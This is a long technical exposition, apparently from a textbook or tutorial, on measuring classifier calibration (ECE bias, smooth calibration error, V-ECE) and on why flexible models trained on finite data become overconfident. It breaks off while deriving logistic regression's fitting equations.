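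A measured ECE therefore combines an upward bias from noise with a downward bias from cancellation, and it can be higher or lower than the true value. Dimitriadis and colleagues analyze this tradeoff for n predictions divided equally among m bins. The variance of each bin's accuracy grows like m/n, while the squared error from averaging across a bin shrinks like 1/m². Their sum is smallest when m grows like the cube root of n. This suggests around 10 bins for 1,000 predictions and 30 for 27,000, but only as orders of magnitude, because the best constant to multiply the cube root by depends on the model. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, also derive an optimal number of bins, using upper bounds on the total bias.

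### Equal-width and equal-count bins

The alternative to equal-width bins is to sort the predictions by confidence and split them into groups of equal size. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave less biased estimates in all their comparisons. The advantage was greatest for models whose confidences are mostly near 1, for which equal-width bins put most predictions in the top bin and leave the others nearly empty.

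With five equal-count bins, the invented network's 800 predictions at 0.99 fill four bins, and the remaining 200 fill the fifth, which has mean confidence 0.765 and accuracy 0.61. The chance level falls slightly, from 0.011 to 0.009. The ECE is still 0.135 because every gap has the same sign, so none cancel when bins are merged. However, the diagram no longer separates predictions at 0.55 confidence from those at 0.85.

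The ECEs of two models with different histograms are not directly comparable with either kind of bin. With the same five equal-width bins, sampling noise alone produces twice as much ECE for the linear model as for the network, so if both were perfectly calibrated, the network would usually have the lower ECE. Also, because one bin holds 80% of the network's predictions, errors in opposite directions within that bin can cancel out of the network's ECE but not the linear model's.

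Minderer and colleagues give the noise bias for the squared gap in a bin of m predictions. If A is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence, the bias is

(Var(A) + Var(C) − 2 Cov(A, C)) / m.

Var(A) is small when accuracy is close to 1, so the bias tends to be smaller for more accurate models. This difference was large enough that, across a family of image classifiers after temperature scaling, ECE rose with classification error for one number of bins and fell with it for another.

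The sweep method of Roelofs and colleagues is one way to choose the number of bins. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then goes back one step. It assumes that a model's true accuracy doesn't fall as its confidence rises, so it treats any fall as noise. Roelofs and colleagues tested it by choosing among three recalibration methods for each of ten networks. The sweep estimate picked the method with the lowest estimated true error for seven networks, and ordinary ECE did so for three.

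### Subtracting the noise

The noise bias is easiest to remove from the squared calibration error. In a bin with a true gap g, the expected squared gap is g² + p(1 − p)/m, treating the confidence as fixed. The second term can be estimated from the bin itself and subtracted:

debiased squared error = Σ_m (|B_m|/n) × [gap² − acc(1 − acc)/(|B_m| − 1)]

This estimator comes from meteorology. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of predictions it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas the number needed for the uncorrected estimate grows linearly.

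For the linear model, the average squared gap is 0.0001 and the correction is 0.0009, so the debiased estimate is negative, which means the gaps are smaller than noise alone would be expected to produce. For the network, the correction lowers the square root of the estimate only from 0.137 to 0.133. The correction does not remove cancellation between errors within a bin, so even a perfect debiased estimate is a lower bound on the true error.

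### Smooth calibration error

ECE can also change sharply when predictions barely move, a weakness that more data can't fix. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, illustrate this with two equally common inputs, one always in class 0 and the other always in class 1. A model that gives both a class-1 probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If the probabilities change to 0.499 for the first input and 0.501 for the second, each prediction is now compared with a true rate of 0 or 1, and the ECE of the class-1 probability jumps from zero to 0.499. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both predictions fall in the middle bin and the measured ECE is zero. An even number puts a bin edge at 0.5, which separates the predictions and gives a measured ECE of 0.499.

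They propose measuring the distance to calibration instead, which is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated. Here it is 0.001. The distance is hard to compute, but smooth calibration error approximates it. Błasiok and colleagues use this definition in their work on proper losses:

smCE = the largest possible average of (Y − f(X)) × η(f(X)),

where η is any function with values between −1 and 1 and a slope no steeper than 1. The function η acts as a weight on the errors. Without the limit on slope, it could switch from −1 to 1 between 0.499 and 0.501, and the formula would give the ECE. With the limit, the two weights differ by at most 0.002, and the smooth calibration error is about 0.0005.

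The smooth error only loosely approximates the true distance, which can be as large as roughly the square root of the smooth error. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) explains that no measure computed from only predictions and labels can guarantee a closer approximation. The smooth error also has a theoretical link to the training loss, which matters for linear models.

For ordinary bins, the 2022 paper recommends shifting all the bin edges by a random amount, measuring the calibration error, and adding the average bin width. The sum is an upper bound on the distance to calibration. With ten bins, the added width is 0.1, which makes the bound too loose to show that a model is well calibrated.

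A related method, *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024), replaces the diagram's bins with a bell-shaped weight that averages the gaps over neighbouring confidences, then computes ECE from the smoothed curve. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the method sets the bell's width automatically, using binary search to find the width that equals the resulting error.

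It is less clear how much the jumps in ECE matter in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) compared binned ECE with a version that smooths the logits and found that the two closely tracked each other on pre-trained image classifiers. The two-point example relies on inputs with opposite labels and almost identical predictions, and this result suggests that such cases had little effect on ECE for those models. The result is not a reason to trust ECE on a small test set, where noise is the larger problem.

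### Isotonic fits and consistency bands

In a small dataset, changing the number of bins slightly can change the reliability diagram a lot. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and got three very different diagrams. With ten bins, the average bin has fewer than nine forecasts, and the observed rain frequency in a bin of that size has a standard error of up to about 0.17.

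Their remedy is isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises. The procedure sorts the predictions by confidence and starts with each outcome as its own group. Wherever accuracy falls from one group to the next, it merges the two and takes their average. Outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The flat stretches of the curve serve as bins, so the data determine how many bins there are and where they lie. In one set of Niamey forecasts, the procedure merged all the probabilities from 21/52 to 42/52 into one bin, and it rained 48% of the time in that bin.

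A consistency band shows how far sampling noise would typically move the fitted curve if the model were calibrated. To build it, we keep the model's own confidences and simulate outcomes under that assumption, so a prediction at 0.8 is correct with probability 0.8. We refit the curve to each of many simulated datasets and shade the middle 90% of the curves at each confidence. The band surrounds the diagonal, and a measured curve that leaves it is hard to explain by chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues prefer this band as the default because it addresses the question most readers of the diagram have.

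A confidence band instead surrounds the measured curve and gives a range for the true accuracy. For the invented network's top bin, the 90% confidence interval is 0.84 to 0.88. The 90% consistency interval is about 0.984 to 0.996, far above the measured accuracy of 0.86. Both kinds of band assume that the test examples are independent. Ten scans from one patient carry less information than one scan from each of ten patients, so a band that treats them as independent is too narrow.

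### V-ECE

Isotonic regression and ordinary bins fit a curve to the test outcomes and measure the gap on the same outcomes. The curve follows some of the noise, which inflates the measured gap. Berta and colleagues avoid this in V-ECE by fitting the curve on one part of the test set and measuring the gap on another.

V-ECE divides the test set into five parts. For each part, it uses the other four to fit a function that estimates accuracy from confidence. It then uses only the direction of the estimated error on the held-out part. A held-out prediction contributes its confidence minus its outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) if the function puts accuracy below confidence, and its outcome minus its confidence if the function puts accuracy above. The average contribution is the estimate of the calibration error.

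If the function gets every direction right, the expected average equals the true ECE. Each wrong direction lowers it, so V-ECE is a lower bound in expectation. For a calibrated model there is no direction to find, and the contributions average about zero instead of the 0.022 that five ordinary bins would give. V-ECE reports negative totals as zero, which leaves a small upward bias for a calibrated model.

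We can split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence by adding up the same contributions separately for predictions judged overconfident and those judged underconfident. In the earlier model, half the predictions were underconfident by 0.10 and half were overconfident by 0.10, so each part would ideally be 0.05.

Testing such an estimator requires knowing the true error. Berta and colleagues therefore took 176 real two-class classifiers, fitted a separate model to the relation between their predictions and the outcomes, and drew new labels from that model. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the draws. Versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%, and the standard version typically recovered 84% of the true ECE.

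The advantage for two classes was modest, though. The estimation errors of ECE with 15 equal-count bins were statistically indistinguishable from those of standard V-ECE, and estimators that reuse the same data were better at ranking the eight models on each dataset. Many of the classifiers were also close to calibrated, with a median true calibration error of 0.012, so the benchmark provides little evidence about badly miscalibrated ones. V-ECE is most useful for deciding whether a model has a real calibration error and in which direction.

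### Comparing a linear model and a network on the same test set

The following procedure keeps the different sources of noise apart.

1. Choose the test set, the bins and the scores before looking at any results. If a difference of 0.02 in calibration error would matter, 1,000 test examples are too few.
2. Train each model several times. Standard errors from the test set don't cover the luck of training, and a network can end up with different weights when its random starting point changes. Logistic regression usually reaches the same weights from the same data, so resample the training examples as well, and give both models the same resamples.
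3. For each run, compute mean confidence minus accuracy. This needs no bins, and for a calibrated model its standard error is the square root of the average of c(1 − c)/n, where c is the confidence. In the invented example, the linear model's difference of 0.01 is 0.8 standard errors and the network's 0.135 is 21.
4. Draw each model's reliability diagram with a consistency band, and its confidence histogram beside it. This catches errors that cancel in the overall difference.
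5. Compute ECE with equal-count bins for several bin numbers. Next to each value, give the model's own chance level, from the same simulation that produces the band. Add V-ECE, with its overconfident and underconfident parts.
6. Report accuracy and at least one proper score, such as cross-entropy or squared error, on the test set. These scores need no bins, and they take account of sharpness, which ECE ignores.
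7. Compare the models example by example. Resample the test examples many times, using the same resample for both models, and look at the spread of the difference in each proper score. Resampling adds noise of its own and pushes ordinary ECE up further, so use a debiased estimate for calibration. Report the spread over training runs separately. Five runs on 1,000 test examples don't amount to 5,000 independent predictions.

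Two proper scores can lead to different conclusions about the same models. If every prediction has its bin's mean confidence, the invented network has a squared error of 0.162 and the linear model 0.173. The difference is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.012 if the two models' errors are unrelated. On cross-entropy, the network scores 0.67 and the linear model 0.52, so the linear model is better by about three standard errors. Nearly all of the network's extra loss comes from its 112 wrong answers at confidence 0.99, each of which has a cross-entropy of 4.6 but a squared error of less than 1.

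## Why does a flexible classifier become overconfident on finite data?

Training on cross-entropy penalizes confident wrong answers only on the training examples, so it doesn't necessarily prevent the ones that raised the neural network's test loss above the linear model's in the invented example. A flexible model can classify every training example correctly, and it can then lower its training loss further just by making its logits larger. To get every training example right, it also has to fit whatever is random in the labels. Enlarging the logits and fitting this randomness both tend to make the model's confidence too high on new inputs.

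### Larger logits and the training loss

An example's margin is the logit of its correct class minus the largest of the other logits, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example with margin m is ln(1 + exp(−m)).

Suppose a two-class model gets every training example right with a margin of 2. Its training loss is 0.127. Doubling all the logits lowers this to 0.018, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.0003. Each further doubling brings the loss closer to zero, so no finite logits minimize it.

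On the test data, suppose the margins are the same size but 10% of the answers are wrong, so that 90% of the margins are 2 and 10% are −2. The test loss is

0.9 × ln(1 + exp(−2)) + 0.1 × ln(1 + exp(2)) = 0.114 + 0.213 = 0.327.

Doubling the logits raises it to 0.418 and raises the confidence from 0.88 to 0.98, while accuracy stays at 90%.

| Size of margins | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Confidence minus test accuracy |
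|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.413 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.327 | −0.02 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 | 0.10 |

The loss on a wrong answer is exactly m higher than on a right one, so the test loss is the training loss plus 0.1m. At first the training loss falls faster than 0.1m grows, so larger logits lower both losses. The test loss is lowest at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2, where confidence equals accuracy. Beyond that point, larger logits still lower the training loss, but they raise the test loss and make the model overconfident.

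The training loss keeps falling past this point because the model makes no errors on the training examples, so training keeps enlarging the logits. If the model also got 10% of the training examples wrong, its training loss would follow the test column of the table, and training would stop enlarging the logits at 2.2.

### Gradient descent on separable data

The example multiplied the logits by hand, but ordinary training has the same effect. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where these steps lead for a linear model when the training data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. After t steps, the weights are

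w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its direction puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the closest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than ln ln t for the rest.

If we ignore the remainder, the closest training examples have a margin of ln t after t steps, and the model's confidence in them is t/(t + 1). The margin is 6.9 after 1,000 steps and 13.8 after a million, so doubling the logits requires squaring the number of steps. The margin grows slowly but without limit, while the direction of the weights, which determines the predicted classes, converges. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes late training in this setting as lengthening the weight vector while turning it slowly.

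Unlike the training loss, the validation loss, measured on held-out examples used to monitor training, can eventually grow. Soudry and colleagues proved that it grows at least in proportion to ln t if the limiting boundary misclassifies even one validation example. They saw a similar pattern when they trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Epoch | Length of weight vector | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
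|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the network's number of validation errors fell, but its validation loss more than doubled. If errors accounted for all of that loss, the average loss per error would have been 4.2 at epoch 50 and 13 at epoch 4,000. A loss of 13 means the network assigned the correct class a probability of about two in a million.

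Soudry and colleagues conclude that the rising loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and they advise monitoring the validation error instead. That is good advice if only the predicted class matters, but the model does get worse for anyone who acts on its probabilities, because it makes its remaining errors with increasing confidence.

The theorem covers linear models and some special cases of networks. *Position* (2026) notes that Lyu and Li extended it in 2020 to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the outputs by a fixed power of that constant. The boundary that training approaches also depends on the optimizer. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam approached a different boundary from gradient descent. But on separable data, any optimizer that drives the training loss towards zero has to enlarge the logits, because no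 finite logits bring the cross-entropy to zero.

Suppressing this growth tests whether it matters in practice. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, removed the part of each update that points along the current weights, since lengthening the weights mostly rescales the logits. With labels for 10% of CIFAR-10, the modified method matched the accuracy of ordinary training but had a lower test loss and less overconfidence. Hedges also proved that, in homogeneous networks, a simplified version stops where only higher confidence, not a better decision boundary, would lower the training loss further. The experiment supports logit growth as a cause of overconfidence, although the method did not eliminate overconfidence.

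### Fitting noisy labels

Logits begin to grow substantially once a model classifies every training example correctly. When the labels are partly random, a model can reach that point only by fitting the randomness, which causes overconfidence even without large logits.

Suppose every input belongs to class 1 with probability 0.8, whatever its features. The best possible classifier always predicts class 1 with confidence 0.8. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training examples closest to the new input and predicts class 1 with probability equal to the fraction of those examples labelled class 1.

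With k = 1, the classifier copies a single label and its confidence is always 1. The copied label is class 1 with probability 0.8, and the prediction is then right 80% of the time. Otherwise the label is class 0 and the prediction is right 20% of the time. The accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the classifier is overconfident by 0.32.

With k = 3, all three labels agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52. Confidence is 1 when they agree and 2/3 otherwise, so mean confidence is 0.52 + 0.48 × 2/3 = 0.84. Class 1 has the majority with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, so accuracy is 0.896 × 0.8 + 0.104 × 0.2 = 0.738. Mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.10. The table gives the same calculation for larger k.

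| Neighbours (k) | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | less than 0.001 | 0.06 |

With only three neighbours, chance both raises confidence and lowers accuracy. If all three labels happen to agree, the confidence is 1, and if two or more happen not to be class 1, the prediction is wrong. With 25 neighbours, the majority is almost always class 1, so the average overconfidence disappears.

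The ECE doesn't disappear, because the share of labels in class 1 still varies around 0.8 with a standard error of 0.08. The confidence is 0.92 if 23 of the 25 labels are in class 1 and 0.68 if 17 are, but the accuracy is 0.8 in both cases. Noise in fitted probabilities therefore makes the highest confidences too high even when the average is right, and people are most likely to act on the most confident predictions.

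In this example, overconfidence depends on how many labels each fitted probability averages. With k = 1, a million training examples give the same overconfidence of 0.32 as a thousand, because each probability still depends on one label. With k = 25, a thousand examples support roughly 40 separate averages, each fairly accurate.

We should ask how many examples determine each probability that the model can adjust locally, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to this ratio. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no trained weights, yet with k = 1 it fits a separate probability to every training example. A network with millions of weights may do the same, or its predictions at a new input may effectively average over many similar examples. Increasing k averages over more examples, but it can make the model too restricted by mixing in distant neighbours whose true probabilities differ.

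Classifiers that fit every noisy training label can still differ in how much that noise affects their predictions on new inputs. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) compared five classifiers that each fitted 4,096 noisy training labels with a training error of 0.1%. The lowest possible error on new inputs was 15%.

| Classifier | Error above the lowest possible |
|---|---|
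| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.1 percentage points |
| Random forest | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 |
| 1-nearest neighbour | 12.5 |
| Single decision tree | 13.1 |

Nikolaou designed the memorize-and-smooth classifier for this comparison. It returns the memorized label for any input in the training set. For any other input, it takes a majority vote over the training examples with the same value of the one informative feature. A single wrong label barely affects this vote. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) had already proved in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that some weighted nearest-neighbour schemes can fit every noisy label and still predict about as well as theory allows. In these schemes, one training example dominates the prediction only when the new input is extremely close to it.

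These results are about predicted classes, so they don't show that the accurate classifiers are calibrated. The memorize-and-smooth classifier is right about 85% of the time on new inputs. It would be close to calibrated if its confidence were the winning class's share of the votes, but overconfident by about 0.15 if its confidence were always 1. So a model can lose almost no accuracy to noisy labels and still be overconfident because its logits are too large.

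### Near-certainty around training points

In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) measured how far the effect of one label reaches in neural image classifiers. They first checked the logits on the training images. In a ResNeXt-50 network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest logit averaged 14.6 and the second largest 0.4. A gap of that size leaves the other nine classes with a combined probability of less than 1 in 100,000.

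They then moved away from the training images and recorded how the softmax outputs changed. In networks trained on 5,000 images, the outputs kept almost all the probability on one class out to about 0.2 or 0.3 of the way to the nearest training image of another class. The same happened in networks trained on random labels, where near-certainty about any class is unjustified because an image gives no information about its label.

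Near-certainty around a training point causes overconfidence when the classes overlap, but does no harm if every new input there belongs to the same class as the training point. Chidambaram and Ge illustrate this with inputs on a line. Suppose class A is spread evenly between 0 and 2, class B is spread evenly between 1 and 3, and the two are equally common. Between 1 and 2, either class is equally likely, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. A network that fits all its training points and is almost certain around each of them will be almost certain across most of this stretch. Half of all inputs fall there, so the network is right about 75% of the time at best, with a confidence near 1.

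Chidambaram and Ge proved a general version for many classes. When enough classes overlap, any model that fits its training data and keeps nearly constant logits around the training points gives probabilities far from the true ones. This remains true after the best possible temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number. The proof's main weakness is its assumption of nearly constant logits, which is an observed property of particular networks and not a consequence of training. The training sets are also small, at 5,000 images each, to save computation. With more images, the nearest training point of another class would be closer.

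Near its training points, a network that fits each label tightly and has large logits behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1.

### Calibration on training and test data

If these explanations are right, a network should look well calibrated on its training data and become overconfident on test data as the two error rates separate. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tested this by splitting the calibration error in two:

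test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|.

The last term is the calibration generalization gap. The inequality is simple arithmetic and holds for any model, so it explains nothing until we know how large the two terms are. Carrell and colleagues make an empirical claim about each. They report that training ECE is usually close to zero for networks trained with cross-entropy, and that the calibration generalization gap is usually no larger than the ordinary generalization gap:

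|test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|.

Together, the claims imply that a network with similar error rates on training and test data is well calibrated on new inputs.

Their experiments used CIFAR-5m, a set of about 5 million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. Nakkiran and colleagues had created it by sampling from an image generator and labelling the results with a large classifier. The dataset was large enough to compare repeated training on a fixed sample with training on new images throughout. In the main experiments, the networks only had to distinguish cars from trucks, and they were trained without data augmentation (adding randomly altered copies of the images).

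The clearest evidence comes from a single vision transformer, a type of image network, trained for 100 epochs on a fixed set of 10,000 images:

- Early in training, at batch 608, its test error was still high but it was well calibrated. Before batch 1,000, its training and test ECE were both below 0.05, even while its test error was above 20%.
- By batch 992, test error had fallen further but test ECE had begun to rise. The network now gave most of its predictions a confidence of 0.9 or more.
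- By batch 4,032, training error and training ECE were near zero and test ECE was close to test error.

The network was therefore best calibrated when it was less accurate. The architecture was the same throughout, so architecture alone can't easily explain the overconfidence.

Carrell and colleagues also trained eight networks on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, for 100 epochs each. Smaller sets gave higher test error, and test ECE rose almost linearly with test error. In a comparison network that received new images at every epoch, test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors, so high test error doesn't by itself cause overconfidence. The networks differed in whether they had reused their training data until they fitted it.

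The bound held throughout training for several kinds of network, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor attention). Experiments with all ten classes and 25,000 images gave similar results.

Neither empirical claim is proved in general, and Carrell and colleagues acknowledge that there are exceptions to both. But part of each follows from arithmetic once the training loss is small. Let p be the probability that the model gives the correct class. For a correct prediction, the gap between the outcome, counted as 1, and the confidence is 1 − p. For a wrong prediction, the outcome is 0 and the gap is the confidence, which is at most 1 − p. Averaging predictions within a bin can only make gaps cancel, and 1 − p is never more than −ln(p). Therefore

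training ECE ≤ average of (1 − p) ≤ training loss.

A network with a training loss of 0.01 can't have a training ECE above 0.01, so a low training ECE needs explaining only earlier in training, when the training loss is still high.

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) found that in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, training ECE started low, rose to a peak and fell again as the network fitted the data. The paper also proves that, with K classes, ECE is at most (K − 1) times the average of exp(−margin), where the margin is the smallest one within a short distance of the input. Once the network fits the training data, all the training margins are large, so this bound is close to zero. On test data the bound can be useless, because a single wrong answer with a margin of −8 contributes about 3,000 to the sum. That raises the average over 1,000 examples by 3, and ECE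 can't exceed 1.

The most extreme case in their experiments was Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of each update across directions. Models trained with it had unusually large training margins and a training ECE near zero, but were severely overconfident on test data.

Part of the bound on the calibration generalization gap also follows from arithmetic. Suppose training error and training ECE are both zero, and the network is overconfident at every confidence level on the test data. Test ECE then equals mean confidence minus accuracy. Since confidence can't exceed 1, test ECE can't exceed 1 − accuracy, which is the test error. The bound is informative mainly before the network fits its training data, where it is only an empirical observation.

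By the same reasoning, test ECE approaches test error as the confidence of every prediction approaches 1. When every prediction has a confidence of 1, all of them fall into one bin, and the gap in that bin is the error rate. In the table of margins, confidence minus accuracy rises to 0.10 and stops, because 10% of the test answers are wrong. A linear model trained on separable data approaches this limit by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, since its weights keep growing in a fixed direction and every test input off the boundary eventually gets a confidence near 1. Other networks approach it only if their logits grow without bound on test inputs as well as on training inputs. The vision transformer came close to the limit within 100 epochs but didn't reach it.

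### What theory proves about flexible models

In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) gave a proof that covers both the noisy labels and the growing logits. They studied logistic regression with at least as many features as training examples, which makes a linear model flexible enough to fit any labels. The features follow a normal distribution, and the true probabilities come from a logistic model with weights w*. The model therefore has the right form, so only the shortage of data can cause overconfidence.

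Their measure of calibration error is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the true probability of each input:

C(w) = average of (σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x))².

This is stricter than ordinary calibration, because a model that always predicts the base rate would fail it. They proved two contrasting results:

- If gradient descent stops at a suitable step, C(w) approaches zero as the number of training examples grows.
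- If it continues indefinitely, C(w) stays above a positive constant and the expected cross-entropy grows without limit.

An input whose true probability is 0.8 illustrates the second result. As the weights grow, the model's probability for that input approaches 0 or 1, so its squared difference from 0.8 approaches 0.64 or 0.04. The positive constant in the theorem has the form exp(−C s), where s is the typical size of the true logits and C is a fixed number. When the true logits are very large, the labels contain almost no noise, and near-certain predictions cause less error.

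Early stopping can also improve accuracy. Wu and colleagues proved that, for some problems of this kind, early stopping needs only polynomially many examples to reach near-optimal accuracy, while any model that fits all its training labels needs exponentially many. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, stopping at a suitable point brought the expected cross-entropy and the error rate close to their lowest possible values. Both rose when the model began to fit every label.

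The main weakness of the positive result is that, although the theorem shows a good stopping step exists, finding it requires knowing w*, which is unknown in practice. The proof also covers only logistic regression, so it suggests a mechanism for deep networks but doesn't guarantee that the result holds for them.

For more general two-class models, Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, proved a counterpart to the decomposition of Carrell and colleagues. It uses smooth calibration error, the alternative to ECE that doesn't jump when predictions barely change. With high probability over the choice of n training examples, every model in a family satisfies

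smooth error on new data ≤ smooth error on training data + complexity term + a term of order 1/√n.

The complexity term is, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, the family's Rademacher complexity. This measures how closely the best model in the family can match random signs, +1 or −1, attached to the training inputs. It shrinks as n grows unless the family can match any pattern of signs. In that case it stays near one half however large n is, and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

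This agrees with the nearest-neighbour example, in which flexibility has to be judged relative to the amount of data. The bound guarantees good calibration for a restricted family with a low training error in this sense, but it doesn't prove that a flexible model must be overconfident. It also doesn't establish Carrell and colleagues' comparison with the ordinary generalization gap, which is a different claim.

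### Conditions that limit overconfidence

Both explanations involve reusing a limited set of examples, so training on new examples should weaken both. In a single pass through the data, the model computes the loss on each example before training on it, so each update follows, on average, the direction that lowers the expected loss. If the model got 10% of new examples wrong, as in the table of margins, larger logits would soon raise its loss on later examples. Memorizing a noisy label wouldn't help either, because the model wouldn't see that example again. The network that Carrell and colleagues trained on new images behaved this way. A single pass removes only one source of miscalibration, because a model too restricted to represent the true probabilities can still be miscalibrated.

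A few passes over the same data may do little damage. Developers increasingly train language models on the same text more than once. These models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and are trained with cross-entropy over the possible tokens. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), the validation loss fell throughout training when the models were trained for 4 passes over their data, but models trained mainly on next-token prediction overfitted when trained for 128. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), Yang, Miao and Bordelon trained small language models on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. The validation loss was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models reached the lowest point in fewer passes, so the safe number depends on the model as well as the data.

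Yang and colleagues also averaged the logits of several independently trained models, which reduced the late rise in validation loss. In their theory for a simpler model, averaging helps by cancelling errors that differ between the trained models. Errors caused by the training examples remain, because all of the models learned from the same examples.

Validation loss can rise without accuracy falling, in language models as well as in the CIFAR-10 network of Soudry and colleagues. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters, trained for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Its accuracy on multiple-choice tests kept improving while its validation loss rose. On these tests, the model is correct if the right answer has the lowest loss of the options, however large that loss is. The paper suggests overconfidence on some passages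 as one explanation for the rising loss.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found something similar in existing models trained further on worked examples of reasoning. With more epochs, the training loss approached zero, the validation loss rose and the models became more confident, yet they solved more problems. Some of the improvement may have come from finishing more answers, since the share they finished rose from 24% after one epoch to 89% after 32. Neither paper provides a reliability diagram for these models, so the rise in validation loss suggests overconfidence but doesn't measure it.

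More data also reduces overconfidence when the model's flexibility stays fixed. The model then estimates each local probability from more labels, and the training set eventually contains conflicting labels that the model can't fit separately. The remaining training errors keep the logits finite. This benefit disappears if the model's flexibility grows as fast as the dataset, as it does for the nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1.

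Early stopping limits how large the logits become and how far the model fits noisy labels. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) randomly changed between 10% and 60% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs. Validation accuracy rose and then fell as the networks fitted the changed labels, and it fell more sharply with more noise. Wu and colleagues relate early stopping to a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. For logistic regression, stopping after t steps of size η gives weights similar to those from a penalty of strength 1/(ηt). The lengths of the two weight vectors differ by a factor of between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees.

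Choosing the stopping point by validation loss doesn't guarantee calibration. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the validation loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after the best possible remapping of the outputs. The two errors were lowest at different epochs, and at the epoch with the lowest total loss, the network was somewhat miscalibrated and hadn't yet become as good as it could at separating the classes.

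A model may fit all its training data and still be nearly calibrated if it makes few errors on new inputs. If such a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is at most its test error. For example, the ECE of a digit classifier that is right 99.5% of the time is then at most 0.005, even if it gives every answer with complete certainty. With noisy labels or overlapping classes, some error is unavoidable, so extreme confidence harms calibration.

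## Is a linear model better calibrated?

Linear models have a reputation for good calibration. *RLIE* (2025), which uses logistic regression to combine rules written by a language model, makes the common argument that neural networks are sometimes overconfident, whereas logistic regression minimizes log-loss, which inherently promotes calibration. According to Błasiok and colleagues, the scikit-learn user guide gives the same reason for calling the library's logistic regression well calibrated by default.

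The argument can't be complete, because neural classifiers usually minimize the same loss. A linear model does have an advantage when there are many examples per feature and the true probabilities have the form it assumes. If either condition fails, the model can be badly miscalibrated.

### What the fitting equations guarantee

Suppose we fit a logistic regression with a bias and no penalty on large weights. At the best fit, the slope of the training loss is zero in every direction. Let p_i be the model's probability of class 1 for training example i, y_i the label (1 or 0) and x_ij the value of feature j. Setting the slopes for the bias and for each weight to zero gives

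Σ_i (p_i − y_i) = 0 and Σ_i (p_i − y_i) x_ij = 0 for every feature j.

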